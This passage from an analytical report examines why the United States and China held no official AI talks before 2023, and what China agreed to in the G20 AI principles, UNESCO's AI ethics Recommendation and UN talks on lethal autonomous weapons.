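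The Geneva meeting went ahead in 2024 even though this gap remained. An official from the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and China sent the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. According to the Asia Society, the lack of expertise and authority is the main reason the channel did not outlast the change of American president. Weak institutions therefore help explain why talks stayed shallow and ended early, but they don't explain why none began sooner, since diplomats can hold a first meeting without engineers. In military AI the gap was also smaller, at least on the American side, where the office that Gregory Allen worked for had some technical staff and a place in the chain of command.

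The pandemic is the easiest explanation to reject as a main cause, because it can't account for the lack of an official channel from 2017 to 2019. Officials also adapted to it. Technology ministers launched the Global Partnership in an online meeting, and the Pentagon and the PLA held defense policy talks by video. But the pandemic may have had an indirect effect by limiting meetings between the leaders. Xi met no American president in person between June 2019 and November 2022, and the AI channel of 2023 came out of a summit. The pandemic also made the rivalry worse, as the two governments blamed each other for the virus.

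### What the nuclear talks suggest

The remaining alternative is that the PLA avoids discussing its forces with anyone, and AI was no exception. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, on which the United States spent 15 years trying to start official talks.

In 2004 Washington began sponsoring a Track 1.5 dialogue with China on nuclear strategy. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), written by two participants, describes the meetings. One of their main purposes was to prepare for official talks, which the Americans repeatedly requested. At a summit in 2006 China committed to an official dialogue, but it never followed through. In 2010 the Pentagon offered an official briefing on its new nuclear strategy, and China declined, probably because it expected to get the information elsewhere. After a friendly summit between Barack Obama and Xi in 2013,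 many of the Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. Beijing still refused, and one participant later complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

The reasons the Chinese gave changed over time. They did not want nuclear weapons to become the center of the relationship, as in the Cold War. They expected the Americans to press them for details about their forces, which they were unwilling to provide. They also thought that talks about strategic stability made little sense when the American arsenal was so much larger. Later they argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The standard answer was that China would engage "when the conditions are ripe", but nobody explained what the conditions were.

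Most of this happened before the rivalry of 2017. In the mid-2000s, American officials still hoped that China would become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order. The refusals of those years are about the best historical evidence of how the PLA and China's political leaders would have treated a sensitive military subject under a milder rivalry, and they are strong evidence against the idea that the AI rivalry was decisive.

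The comparison isn't perfect. China kept its nuclear forces secret partly because they were small, and an enemy who knew too much might have been able to destroy them in a first strike. Nothing quite like this applied to AI. The secrecy also came partly from an older rivalry. Worsening relations visibly damaged the unofficial dialogue as well. China was not ready to host the session planned for Beijing in the fall of 2018, and in May 2019, for the first time in several years, no officers from its missile force attended. Santoro and Gromoll weren't sure why. It may have been a protest against sanctions, or just trouble with customs and immigration.

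Their account also shows that the PLA could become less secretive. At first no officers from the missile force attended. From the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually they moved to the table and presented papers. The two sides needed three to five years to trust each other enough to speak freely. The Pentagon made its two AI requests within about four years, so on this timetable the PLA might have become more open if the effort had lasted longer in better conditions.

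The evidence of secrecy about AI is more direct, though most of it comes from American analysts. In CNAS's 2024 testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a researcher described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy".

Two pieces of evidence suggest that China's secrecy depended partly on its relations with the other country. Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post that Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, called on Beijing to set up the kind of channels with Washington that it had recently worked to set up with some of its neighbors. And Stokes and Cooper recount that in 2015 China accepted a link between its space-tracking institute and the American military's space operations center. Before that, an American warning about a possible collision in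 orbit had to pass through the Pentagon, the State Department, the embassy in Beijing and the Chinese foreign ministry. So in a calmer year China was willing to open a narrow technical channel with the United States. But a collision warning reveals little about how a country's satellites work, and the PLA might have found notifications about AI-enabled systems more acceptable than a discussion of how it tests them.

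### Talks with allies and with Russia

The United States discussed AI risk officially with friendly governments, so lack of interest alone does not explain why it had no official channel with China. It took part in the Global Partnership, and in September 2020 the Pentagon brought together defense officials from 13 countries, including the United States, in the AI Partnership for Defense, where they compared ways of putting ethical principles for military AI into practice. In 2021 the United States and the European Union set up a Trade and Technology Council, which published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management in December 2022.

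This supports the crowding-out claim to some extent. American officials were interested enough in AI ethics and reliability to hold meetings on them, and they chose to meet with allies. But the meetings mostly covered subjects that allies have special reasons to discuss, such as common standards and whether their forces can operate together. None of these groups dealt with the risk of accidental war that worried Gregory Allen, which allies have no need to discuss.

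Russia is therefore the more useful comparison. The United States had imposed sanctions on it over Crimea, election interference and hacking, so relations were hardly better than with China. Yet the two governments had their strategic security dialogue, and in June 2021 Biden and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on strategic stability. The NSCAI's advice to raise AI in that dialogue suggests that officials had discussed it little there by early 2021. Washington broke off the dialogue when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

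The United States had an official forum with Russia in which AI could have come up, but apparently gave it little attention there. It asked China to discuss AI, but the two countries had no comparable forum. The hostility was similar in both cases. The main difference was that Russia, unlike China, had been holding arms talks with the United States for half a century and had learned to treat them as normal business between enemies. The Russian case also suggests that AI might have been a minor item on the agenda before 2023 even if China had agreed to a strategic dialogue.

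### Why a channel opened in 2023

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after the Commerce Department tightened its October 2022 chip controls. Intense technological competition therefore did not by itself rule out an official channel.

The two governments also reached agreements on AI despite their rivalry in 2026. In September, a year after Trump had escalated the trade war, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That same week, the Commerce Department had again moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,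 Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent argued that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". These cases are weaker evidence about 2019, because by 2026 both governments had far more reason to worry about AI.

There is still a good case that rivalry was the reason. Competition over chips is separate from the political mood between the two governments, and that mood had improved by November 2023. In February of that year, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Austin tried to call his counterpart on the defense telephone link, but Kimmel recalls that the PLA did not connect the call. The San Francisco summit was an attempt to repair relations, and an AI dialogue was convenient to announce there. War on the Rocks would expect China to use a new channel in this way.

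In 2017 relations were fairly good but interest in AI risk was low, and no channel opened. In the spring and summer of 2023 interest was high but relations were bad, and still no channel opened. In November 2023, when interest was high and relations had improved, the two presidents agreed on one. On this evidence, a channel required both interest and better relations. But these are only three observations, and the second is weak because even two friendly governments might have taken most of a year after ChatGPT to arrange official talks.

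Rivalry also can't explain why China agreed to AI talks but refused further nuclear talks, since the rivalry was the same in both cases. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. By the following May, according to Asia Financial, Beijing had declined a follow-up meeting and had not responded in substance to American proposals on matters such as advance notice of missile tests. In the same months, it agreed to go ahead with the first AI talks. The nuclear proposals asked China to do specific things with its forces, while the AI talks asked only for an exchange of views. The AI talks also went through the foreign ministry, whereas the Pentagon had requested an exchange between militaries. The opening of 2023 is therefore good evidence about China's willingness to hold civilian talks, but very little evidence about whether the PLA had changed its mind.

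### How much each explanation accounts for

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | No channel while competition is intense | A channel in 2023, under chip controls but during a thaw |
| Little interest in AI risk | Almost no official AI talks with anyone before ChatGPT, and talks soon after | Some talks with allies from 2020; a US–China agreement within a year of ChatGPT |
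| Trump's dislike of regulation | No AI talks with allies either, and a quick change under Biden | The US joined the Global Partnership under Trump; Biden took almost three years to agree on a channel with China |
| PLA secrecy | Refusals in good times and bad, on any sensitive weapon | China resisted official nuclear talks from 2004 to 2019; the PLA refused to discuss AI |
| No competent agency | No talks until both sides have one | Diplomats met in Geneva without one |
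| The pandemic | Talks before 2020, then a gap | No channel before 2020; other official talks continued by video |

Most of these explanations are compatible. Rivalry made it politically risky to propose talks, since an official in either capital who did so could look naive or disloyal. Interest in AI risk was also low, so few officials thought the issue was worth that danger. After ChatGPT the benefits of talking looked larger, and during the thaw of late 2023 proposing talks became less risky.

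The reasons differ for civilian and military talks. Low interest is probably the main reason there was no civilian dialogue until the end of 2022, followed by American distrust of open-ended dialogue. Rivalry then delayed the civilian channel by some months in 2023, certainly less than a year, and preparation would have taken part of that time anyway. The American side was interested enough in military talks, and the PLA's secrecy looks like the largest obstacle to them. Rivalry comes next, because it strengthened the PLA's reasons for secrecy and interrupted the regular contact that had slowly weakened those reasons in the nuclear dialogue.

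Rivalry also seems to limit how far talks can go once they begin. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They thought most were valuable, but gave only two a better than even chance of a productive discussion: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups were small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. By then, though, a lack of interest in AI risk could not explain the officials' pessimism.

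Even if relations had stayed as they were in early 2017, the two militaries would probably not have held an official exchange on AI before 2023. The nuclear record suggests a low probability and the 2015 space link a somewhat higher one, so perhaps one chance in four is reasonable. A civilian exchange would have been more likely, but AI would probably have been one item among many in a broader dialogue on technology or security.

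## What did China agree to at the G20 and UNESCO?

China endorsed two international texts on AI, although the Chinese and US governments held no bilateral talks on the subject. In June 2019, China and the United States both supported the G20 AI Principles. In November 2021, China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in adopting a Recommendation on AI ethics. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. Neither text is legally binding.

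### From the OECD to the G20

The G20 principles came almost entirely from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee decided to convene a group of experts. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities took part, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Between September 2018 and February 2019 they met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The OECD's council adopted the resulting text on May 22, 2019.

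The OECD then had 36 members, and six other countries signed up at the start, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. Any other nonmember could also join, but China did not.

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and put AI on the agenda, for the first time according to The Japan Times. The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Ibaraki prefecture on June 8 and 9 and committed themselves to a "human centered approach to AI" in their statement (G20, 2019). Principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation" would guide this approach, and the ministers attached them in an annex and described them as non-binding. The G20's leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month.

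The five principles are:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centered values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge a decision that harms them;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability of those who build and run AI systems.

The annex also recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the infrastructure and data sharing that AI needs, adapt their regulations (for example by letting companies test systems in controlled settings), prepare workers for changes in the labor market, and cooperate internationally.

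The principle on robustness is the closest to what people now call AI safety. Under it, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. Developers should also manage risks continuously and keep records that make it possible to trace a system's decisions. The principle does not cover weapons or loss of control of a system, which is unsurprising given what governments thought the risks were in 2019.

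### What the G20 kept and what it dropped

Only 18 days separated the OECD's adoption from the ministers' statement, which left little time to renegotiate. The G20 kept the principles word for word. The passage on human-centered values looks most awkward for Beijing. Under it, AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout a system's life. The next sentence lists what these include, such as freedom, dignity and autonomy, privacy, equality, fairness and labor rights. The G20 changed only the spelling of a few words in this passage.

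What did change was the text around the principles.

| Subject | OECD, May 2019 | G20, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Applies to all "AI actors" | Same sentence |
| Other mentions of democracy and human rights | The preamble notes AI's implications for both | No preamble, and neither appears in the ministers' own paragraphs on AI |
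| Definitions | Five, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
| Status of the principles | Adherents should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| Status of the advice to governments | Adherents should implement it | The G20 "takes note of" it |
| Follow-up | A committee reports on implementation after five years | No equivalent |

Omitting the definitions may matter more than it seems, because the duty to respect human rights falls on "AI actors", which the OECD defines to include organizations that deploy or operate AI. That would easily cover a police ministry running a facial recognition network. Without the definition, a government can more easily read the same sentence as advice to companies. There is no evidence that anyone removed the definitions for this purpose, and the ministers may just have wanted a short annex.

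The difference between "supports" and "takes note of" was almost certainly deliberate. In diplomacy, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without approving or disapproving. So China endorsed the five principles, including the reference to democratic values, but not the advice on what governments should do about them. That advice includes working together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which is an odd request to make of a country outside the OECD. But India, Russia and several other G20 members had not signed up to the OECD text either, and any of them could have asked for the weaker wording.

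China could endorse "democratic values" and the rule of law without conceding anything about how it governs, because the G20 (2019) annex defines neither democracy nor the rule of law. The Communist Party already lists both among its "core socialist values" and describes China's political system as a form of democracy.

On June 17, 2019, eight days after the G20 ministers finished, an expert committee appointed by the Chinese government published the eight governance principles that An Gang later listed. They cover much of the same ground as the G20's, and they also call for more transparent and explainable systems. The differences are mostly political. The Chinese committee left out democratic values, began with "harmony and friendliness", and wanted any international framework to respect each country's own principles and practices. That last condition would have given foreign governments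 less standing to object to Chinese surveillance. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, advises European policymakers to treat Beijing's rhetoric on AI ethics "with great caution" for reasons like this.

### Xi's proposal for a meeting on AI

The G20 returned to the principles in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency. Saudi Arabia held an online event on June 1 about trustworthy AI in the pandemic response and sent G20 governments short questionnaires about AI in health and education, according to the Saudi G20 Presidency's *Summary of Discussions from the G20 AI Dialogue in 2020*. In July the digital ministers reaffirmed their support for the principles and gave examples of national policies that advanced them, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*.

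In *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future*, a video speech to G20 leaders on November 21, 2020, Xi said that China supported more dialogue on AI and proposed a meeting "in due course to advance the G20 AI Principles". The Chinese original is slightly firmer, referring to a dedicated meeting and to putting the principles into practice. China's foreign ministry kept the proposal in its much shorter summary of the speech, *Xi Jinping Attends Session I of 15th G20 Leaders' Summit* (2020), which suggests that officials considered it more than a passing remark.

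This is the most senior Chinese offer of official talks on AI from the period. It came while Fu Ying was publicly arguing for official discussions between the two countries, and it used a text that Washington had already accepted. But the offer was made to 20 members, had no date or host, and concerned civilian principles, so it would not have helped American officials learn how the PLA tested its systems.

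No G20 meeting of this kind seems to have followed before 2023. But Xi wasn't necessarily putting the meeting off politely when he said "in due course". In the same speech, he used the phrase when proposing an international conference on food loss, which China hosted in Jinan ten months later.

There is also no clear sign that the United States turned the proposal down. It reached Washington between an election and a change of president, during a pandemic, and the G20 already had a digital task force that could discuss AI. Alongside the proposal, Xi asked the G20 to "level the playing field for high-tech companies from all countries", which American officials would naturally have heard as a complaint about Huawei, and he promoted China's own data security initiative as a basis for global rules. American officials could reasonably have expected the meeting to be partly about those subjects.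 But the proposal may have lapsed simply because nobody, including China, organized the meeting.

The nearest thing to a follow-up was an unofficial forum on AI cooperation and governance, which Tsinghua University held in December 2020 with support from the UN Development Programme. Its 70 guests came from governments, international organizations, universities and businesses. According to the Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020*, the organizers released the resulting white paper during the G20 summit of 2021. A university event can't commit governments, and although the organizers evidently had the G20 in mind, it's unclear whether the forum was connected to Xi's proposal.

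### How UNESCO's members negotiated their text

UNESCO's Recommendation took longer to draft and the process was more open, with China taking part from the start. In November 2019, UNESCO's members directed its director-general to prepare a text on AI ethics. They chose to make it a recommendation, which, unlike a treaty, countries do not ratify.

The director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO then ran a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments, according to its *First Draft of the Recommendation* (2020). The experts revised the text again, and in September 2020 it went to governments, 48 of which sent comments.

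Governments negotiated the Recommendation online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) counts about 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. They got through only a small part of the text at the April session. Before the June session, experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours over three weeks on more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Governments approved the draft on June 25, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on November 23.

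The rapporteur named the countries that wanted their objections on record, and Russia and Iran appear most often. Russia opposed the term "gender diversity" and thought the section on monitoring and evaluation was premature. Iran wanted states, as well as people, to be informed when an algorithm makes a decision. Both objected to giving human rights precedence over local customs. Among American partners, Singapore worried that a clause on sharing code in serious cases could violate intellectual property rights and weaken cybersecurity, and Japan did not want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI.

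China isn't on the list, which shows that it asked for no reservation. It may still have been active in the negotiation, because the rapporteur often attributed proposals only to "a few" or "some" member states.

In one of those unattributed proposals, a few members asked for language against "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions without UN approval. China had been complaining about American restrictions on its technology companies for two years by then and may have been sympathetic. Most members answered that sanctions were outside UNESCO's mandate. Iran tried again in June, got little support, and settled for the words "including through multilateralism" in the preamble. China did not hold up the text over the issue.

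UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is much longer and more specific than the G20 principles. It includes assessments of AI's ethical impact, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Taken literally, that rule would cover autonomous weapons, but the Recommendation applies only to matters within UNESCO's mandate, and no military treats UNESCO as an authority on weapons.

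### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The Recommendation's most discussed sentence, at the end of a paragraph on proportionality, is "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The paragraph defines neither term. It requires AI methods to suit a legitimate aim and respect human rights, and a government that considers its surveillance lawful and targeted could claim to meet those requirements. The Recommendation also affirms national sovereignty over data, meaning that states can regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories", a position China has long defended.

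Governments examined this paragraph with the rest before the June session, and the rapporteur recorded no dispute over the sentence. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reported that officials presenting the Recommendation acknowledged "difficult conversations" during the negotiation but named no country. IPS noted that UNESCO's members included states known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents.

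English-language media mostly treated China's endorsement as a joke. Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021) describes the coverage as scoffing. Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021) summarizes a Politico report that called the endorsement the first time China had backed an international organization's principles against mass surveillance with AI. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* cited the British research firm Comparitech as saying that 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities were in China. The Chinese government does not seem to have said publicly how it understood the sentence, or whether it thought any of its own practices would have to change.

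The mockery was partly mistaken, because it confused China's national social credit system with some cities' scoring of individuals. China has no national score for its citizens. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee describes the national system as fragmented, barely digitalized and aimed mostly at businesses. Some cities did try scoring individuals, starting in the early 2010s. Rongcheng planned to take points off for littering and jaywalking, and Suining reportedly did so for petitioning the government. Chinese official media criticized several of these schemes, and in 2019 the central government said that scores could not be used to punish people. Wenzhou limited its scheme to encouragement that year, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its own voluntary, with rewards but no penalties.

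By the time China endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation's ban on social scoring, it had already abandoned most of what foreigners meant by the term, for domestic reasons. A month later, in December 2021, it further limited the kinds of behavior that its social credit system could record. Given what had happened since 2019, it would very likely have done so without the Recommendation.

China was not, however, keeping the part of the pledge on mass surveillance, which was central to how it policed dissent and Xinjiang. There is no sign that the Recommendation led Beijing to reduce it. Brussee argues that the fascination with an imaginary social credit score distracts from this more serious problem. China's endorsement had much the same effect, because the pledge against social scoring, which China was already keeping, received as much attention as the one against mass surveillance.

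UNESCO has an optional "readiness assessment" that could show what members have done since. In it, a government answers questions about its laws, institutions and use of AI. More than 70 countries had taken part by June 2025, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025), but it is unclear whether China was one of them. Neither China nor the United States sent a government delegation to UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Bangkok that month, although 35 ministers from other countries attended.

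### The United States in and out of UNESCO

The United States did not adopt the Recommendation. In October 2017, the Trump administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO, citing unpaid dues, a need for reform and bias against Israel. The withdrawal took effect at the end of 2018, and the United States attended the 2021 negotiations on the text as a non-member observer.

The United States belonged to the United Nations but not to UNESCO in November 2021, when UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. Lists of AI agreements sometimes count the United States among the adopters, an easy mistake because both organizations had 193 members at the time, though not the same 193 countries.

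The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, a year and a half after the vote, and became one of the states to which the Recommendation is addressed. American officials justified the return largely by the need to keep China from gaining influence in their absence, including over AI standards. In this case, rivalry led the United States to rejoin a body where it would have to work with China.

In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, according to *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网). Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the country gives notice, so the United States is due to leave on December 31, 2026.

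Neither withdrawal had much to do with China. This matters for the crowding-out claim because the American absence in 2021 is the main reason the Recommendation was not an agreement between the two powers. That absence came from a quarrel over Israel and how UNESCO was run, and the Trump administration would probably have left even if the rivalry in AI had been milder.

### Was any of this cooperation?

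The G20 principles count as cooperation under the broad definition that Bucknall and colleagues use. China and the United States could each have blocked the text, but both supported it less than a month after the United States had restricted sales to Huawei. This refutes the strong version of the crowding-out claim, that rivalry prevented all cooperation.

But this cooperation was very limited. The OECD had written the principles with American participation and without China, so the two countries didn't have to work out a common position. China accepted a finished text, and the United States accepted China's support for it. Afterward, neither country had any obligation to the other, such as to send reports, share test results or meet again.

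The UNESCO Recommendation doesn't count as US–China cooperation even by the broad definition. China adopted it as a member, while American officials were only observers. The South China Morning Post reported that in July 2021, weeks after the negotiation ended, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told a conference in Washington, "We can't let China write the rules around AI". The Biden administration probably agreed with most of the Recommendation, but it was trying to set norms with its allies and saw China's part in writing them as a danger.

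The G20 principles also allow an unusually clear test of the weaker claim, that rivalry made cooperation shallower. They are based on the OECD text, which the United States and its allies had agreed among themselves, so comparing the two shows what changed once China and other outsiders had to agree too. If rivalry had done much damage, the G20 text should be much weaker. The principles survived intact, but the definitions, the firm advice to governments and the five-year review were dropped. These are real losses, though some may reflect the nature of the G20, which has no permanent staff to carry out a review. Rivalry accounts for at most a small part of the shallowness, because the text was already voluntary when close allies agreed on it, presumably because no government wanted binding rules on AI in 2019.

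### Cheap words or common language?

Both texts were non-binding, so critics can easily object that agreeing to them required little. Journalists raised this objection as soon as UNESCO presented the Recommendation. Officials could only reply that the world "needs" such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to IPS.

The negotiating record supports the critics, since it shows that members were willing to promise more because the text was not binding. At Russia's request, they added that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". They then cited its voluntary status as a reason to keep strong language elsewhere. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic law, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding and each country's laws would prevail anyway. Members kept the wording on companies for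 the same reason.

Russia and Iran disputed details of the text even though it was voluntary, so some governments thought the wording mattered. Yet China did not ask for a reservation on a sentence that described a central part of its own policing. It may have agreed with the sentence, planned to interpret it narrowly, or judged that a public objection would do it more harm than signing. Its later conduct fits the last two explanations better. Gregory Allen's complaint that China takes credit for such gestures without accepting the burdens that come with them seems fair here too.

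The usual reply is that even empty promises give governments a common language. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit often critical of governments' use of AI, called the text an important contribution in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, even though it has no legal force, and wished that the EU's draft law on AI had some of the same language. Turobov (2025) makes a stronger claim in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*. He and his colleagues examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those on AI governance never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. He takes this as evidence that the G20 built up cooperation while everyone else talked about an arms race.

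That finding is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because a document that needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing is unlikely to describe their rivalry, however bad it is. Diplomats can keep a dispute out of a text even when their governments aren't cooperating.

Xi's 2020 speech is better evidence for the reply. When he proposed talks on AI, he cited principles that the OECD had written without China, because the other leaders had already accepted them. He did not start from China's own eight principles or ask for a new text. Later texts have cited both the G20 principles and the Recommendation in the same way. A shared vocabulary of transparency, safety and accountability probably spared later negotiators some argument, though it's hard to believe any agreement depended on it.

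The shared vocabulary also hid disagreements. Two governments can both support "democratic values" and oppose "mass surveillance" while meaning quite different things, and neither the G20 nor UNESCO had a procedure for checking what each government meant. The Star reported that Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said in Bangkok in 2025 that countries could easily agree on terms such as transparency but found it much harder to turn them into measures.

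Both texts also left out military AI, where the lack of talks mattered most. The G20's ministers were responsible for trade and the digital economy, and UNESCO deals with education, science and culture, so neither body could ask the PLA or the Pentagon how it kept an AI system from starting a war.

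## What cooperation continued in arms talks, technical standards and research?

Chinese and American officials discussed military AI in one setting before 2023, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Engineers from the two countries also wrote technical standards together, and their researchers published joint papers on AI safety. Some of this cooperation had much more to do with AI risk than the rest.

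### The UN group on autonomous weapons

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but they are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The treaty's members began informal talks about them in 2014 and first convened the expert group in November 2017. Member states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups can all attend. In *Report on Activities*, written for a coalition that wants a ban, Wareham (2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session, including China and the United States. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a conclusion.

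The expert group's main achievement in the period was 11 guiding principles. Delegates agreed on ten in 2018 but called them only "possible" principles. In 2019 they dropped that word and added an eleventh, and the treaty's members adopted all 11 in November. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin) reproduces the text.

Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Governments developing a new weapon should determine whether using it would be illegal, protect it against hacking, and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire it. They should also assess and reduce risks while designing, testing and deploying such systems.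 Under the eleventh principle, the interaction between people and machines should keep a weapon's use lawful, but the amount of human involvement needed depends on the circumstances.

These principles address the danger of military accidents more directly than anything in the G20 or UNESCO texts, because they concern weapons and how armed forces test them. But no government has to report which risks it assessed or how, and judging by Gregory Allen's complaint in 2022, Washington had learned little about the PLA's testing from China's agreement to the principles.

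The United States also weakened some of the group's language. Most delegations wanted the 2019 report to refer to "human control" over weapons, as earlier reports had. The Americans objected that people could understand "control" in different, even contradictory, ways. They preferred "human judgment", the term in the Pentagon's directive, which requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase at the Americans' insistence. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin name Brazil and Costa Rica, but not China, as the notable critics.

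### China's proposed ban

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modeled on the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers. Its paper for the April 2018 session left this out. On the last day of that session, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation told them the ban would not cover development or production. *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that, on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

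The 2018 paper also defined the weapons very narrowly. It gave them five characteristics:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- no way to stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

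As Kania pointed out, a weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, and so would one that could tell soldiers from civilians. A ban based on it would cover very little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not stop. The PLA's own definition was much broader. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets.

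In his CSIS article, Gregory Allen saw a gap between China's words and its conduct, because Chinese companies, including some owned by the military, were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. China wasn't strictly contradicting itself, since the ban it proposed would have allowed companies to develop and build such weapons, and most of the weapons would not have met the ban's definition anyway, but this also shows how little China was offering to give up.

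Kania suspected that China might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its options open. That is plausible, and it would make the proposal part of the rivalry. But China had already supported a protocol in 2016, before either government treated AI as a major field of competition. The PLA may also have had its own reasons to accept limits on autonomy. Kania describes a command culture so centralized that the PLA hesitates to give even human subordinates much independence.

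The group has since moved toward a broader definition, which could include weapons that are easy to switch off. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which delegates had reached provisional consensus, begins its definition with weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

### China's 2021 paper and the American position

In December 2021, China submitted a paper on military AI in general to the treaty's review conference, which is held every five years. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021).

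American officials could have agreed with much of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It called for reliable systems, trained operators and research on potential risks, and warned against the premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences. It said weapons should remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. It also warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

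Other parts were fairly clearly aimed at Washington. China urged major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and opposed "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security". It also wanted governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which would have included American export controls. The paper proposed no exchange of test results and no way to check compliance. It did call for "policy dialogue and exchanges", although the PLA had refused to discuss the subject with the Pentagon.

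The United States thought that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could make it easier to follow, for example by making weapons more accurate and so sparing civilians. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* records that the United States promoted a voluntary code of conduct in 2021. In 2022, it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices. These were most relevant to weapons that operators rely on to select a target, without having chosen a specific one before switching the weapon on.

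China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) explained the country's position in more detail. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five characteristics and which governments should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which can be highly autonomous but always remain under human control. This leaves a large gap, because a weapon that hunts people without any human involvement but has an off switch doesn't clearly belong in either category. Such weapons are the kind that worries most supporters of a treaty.

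| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
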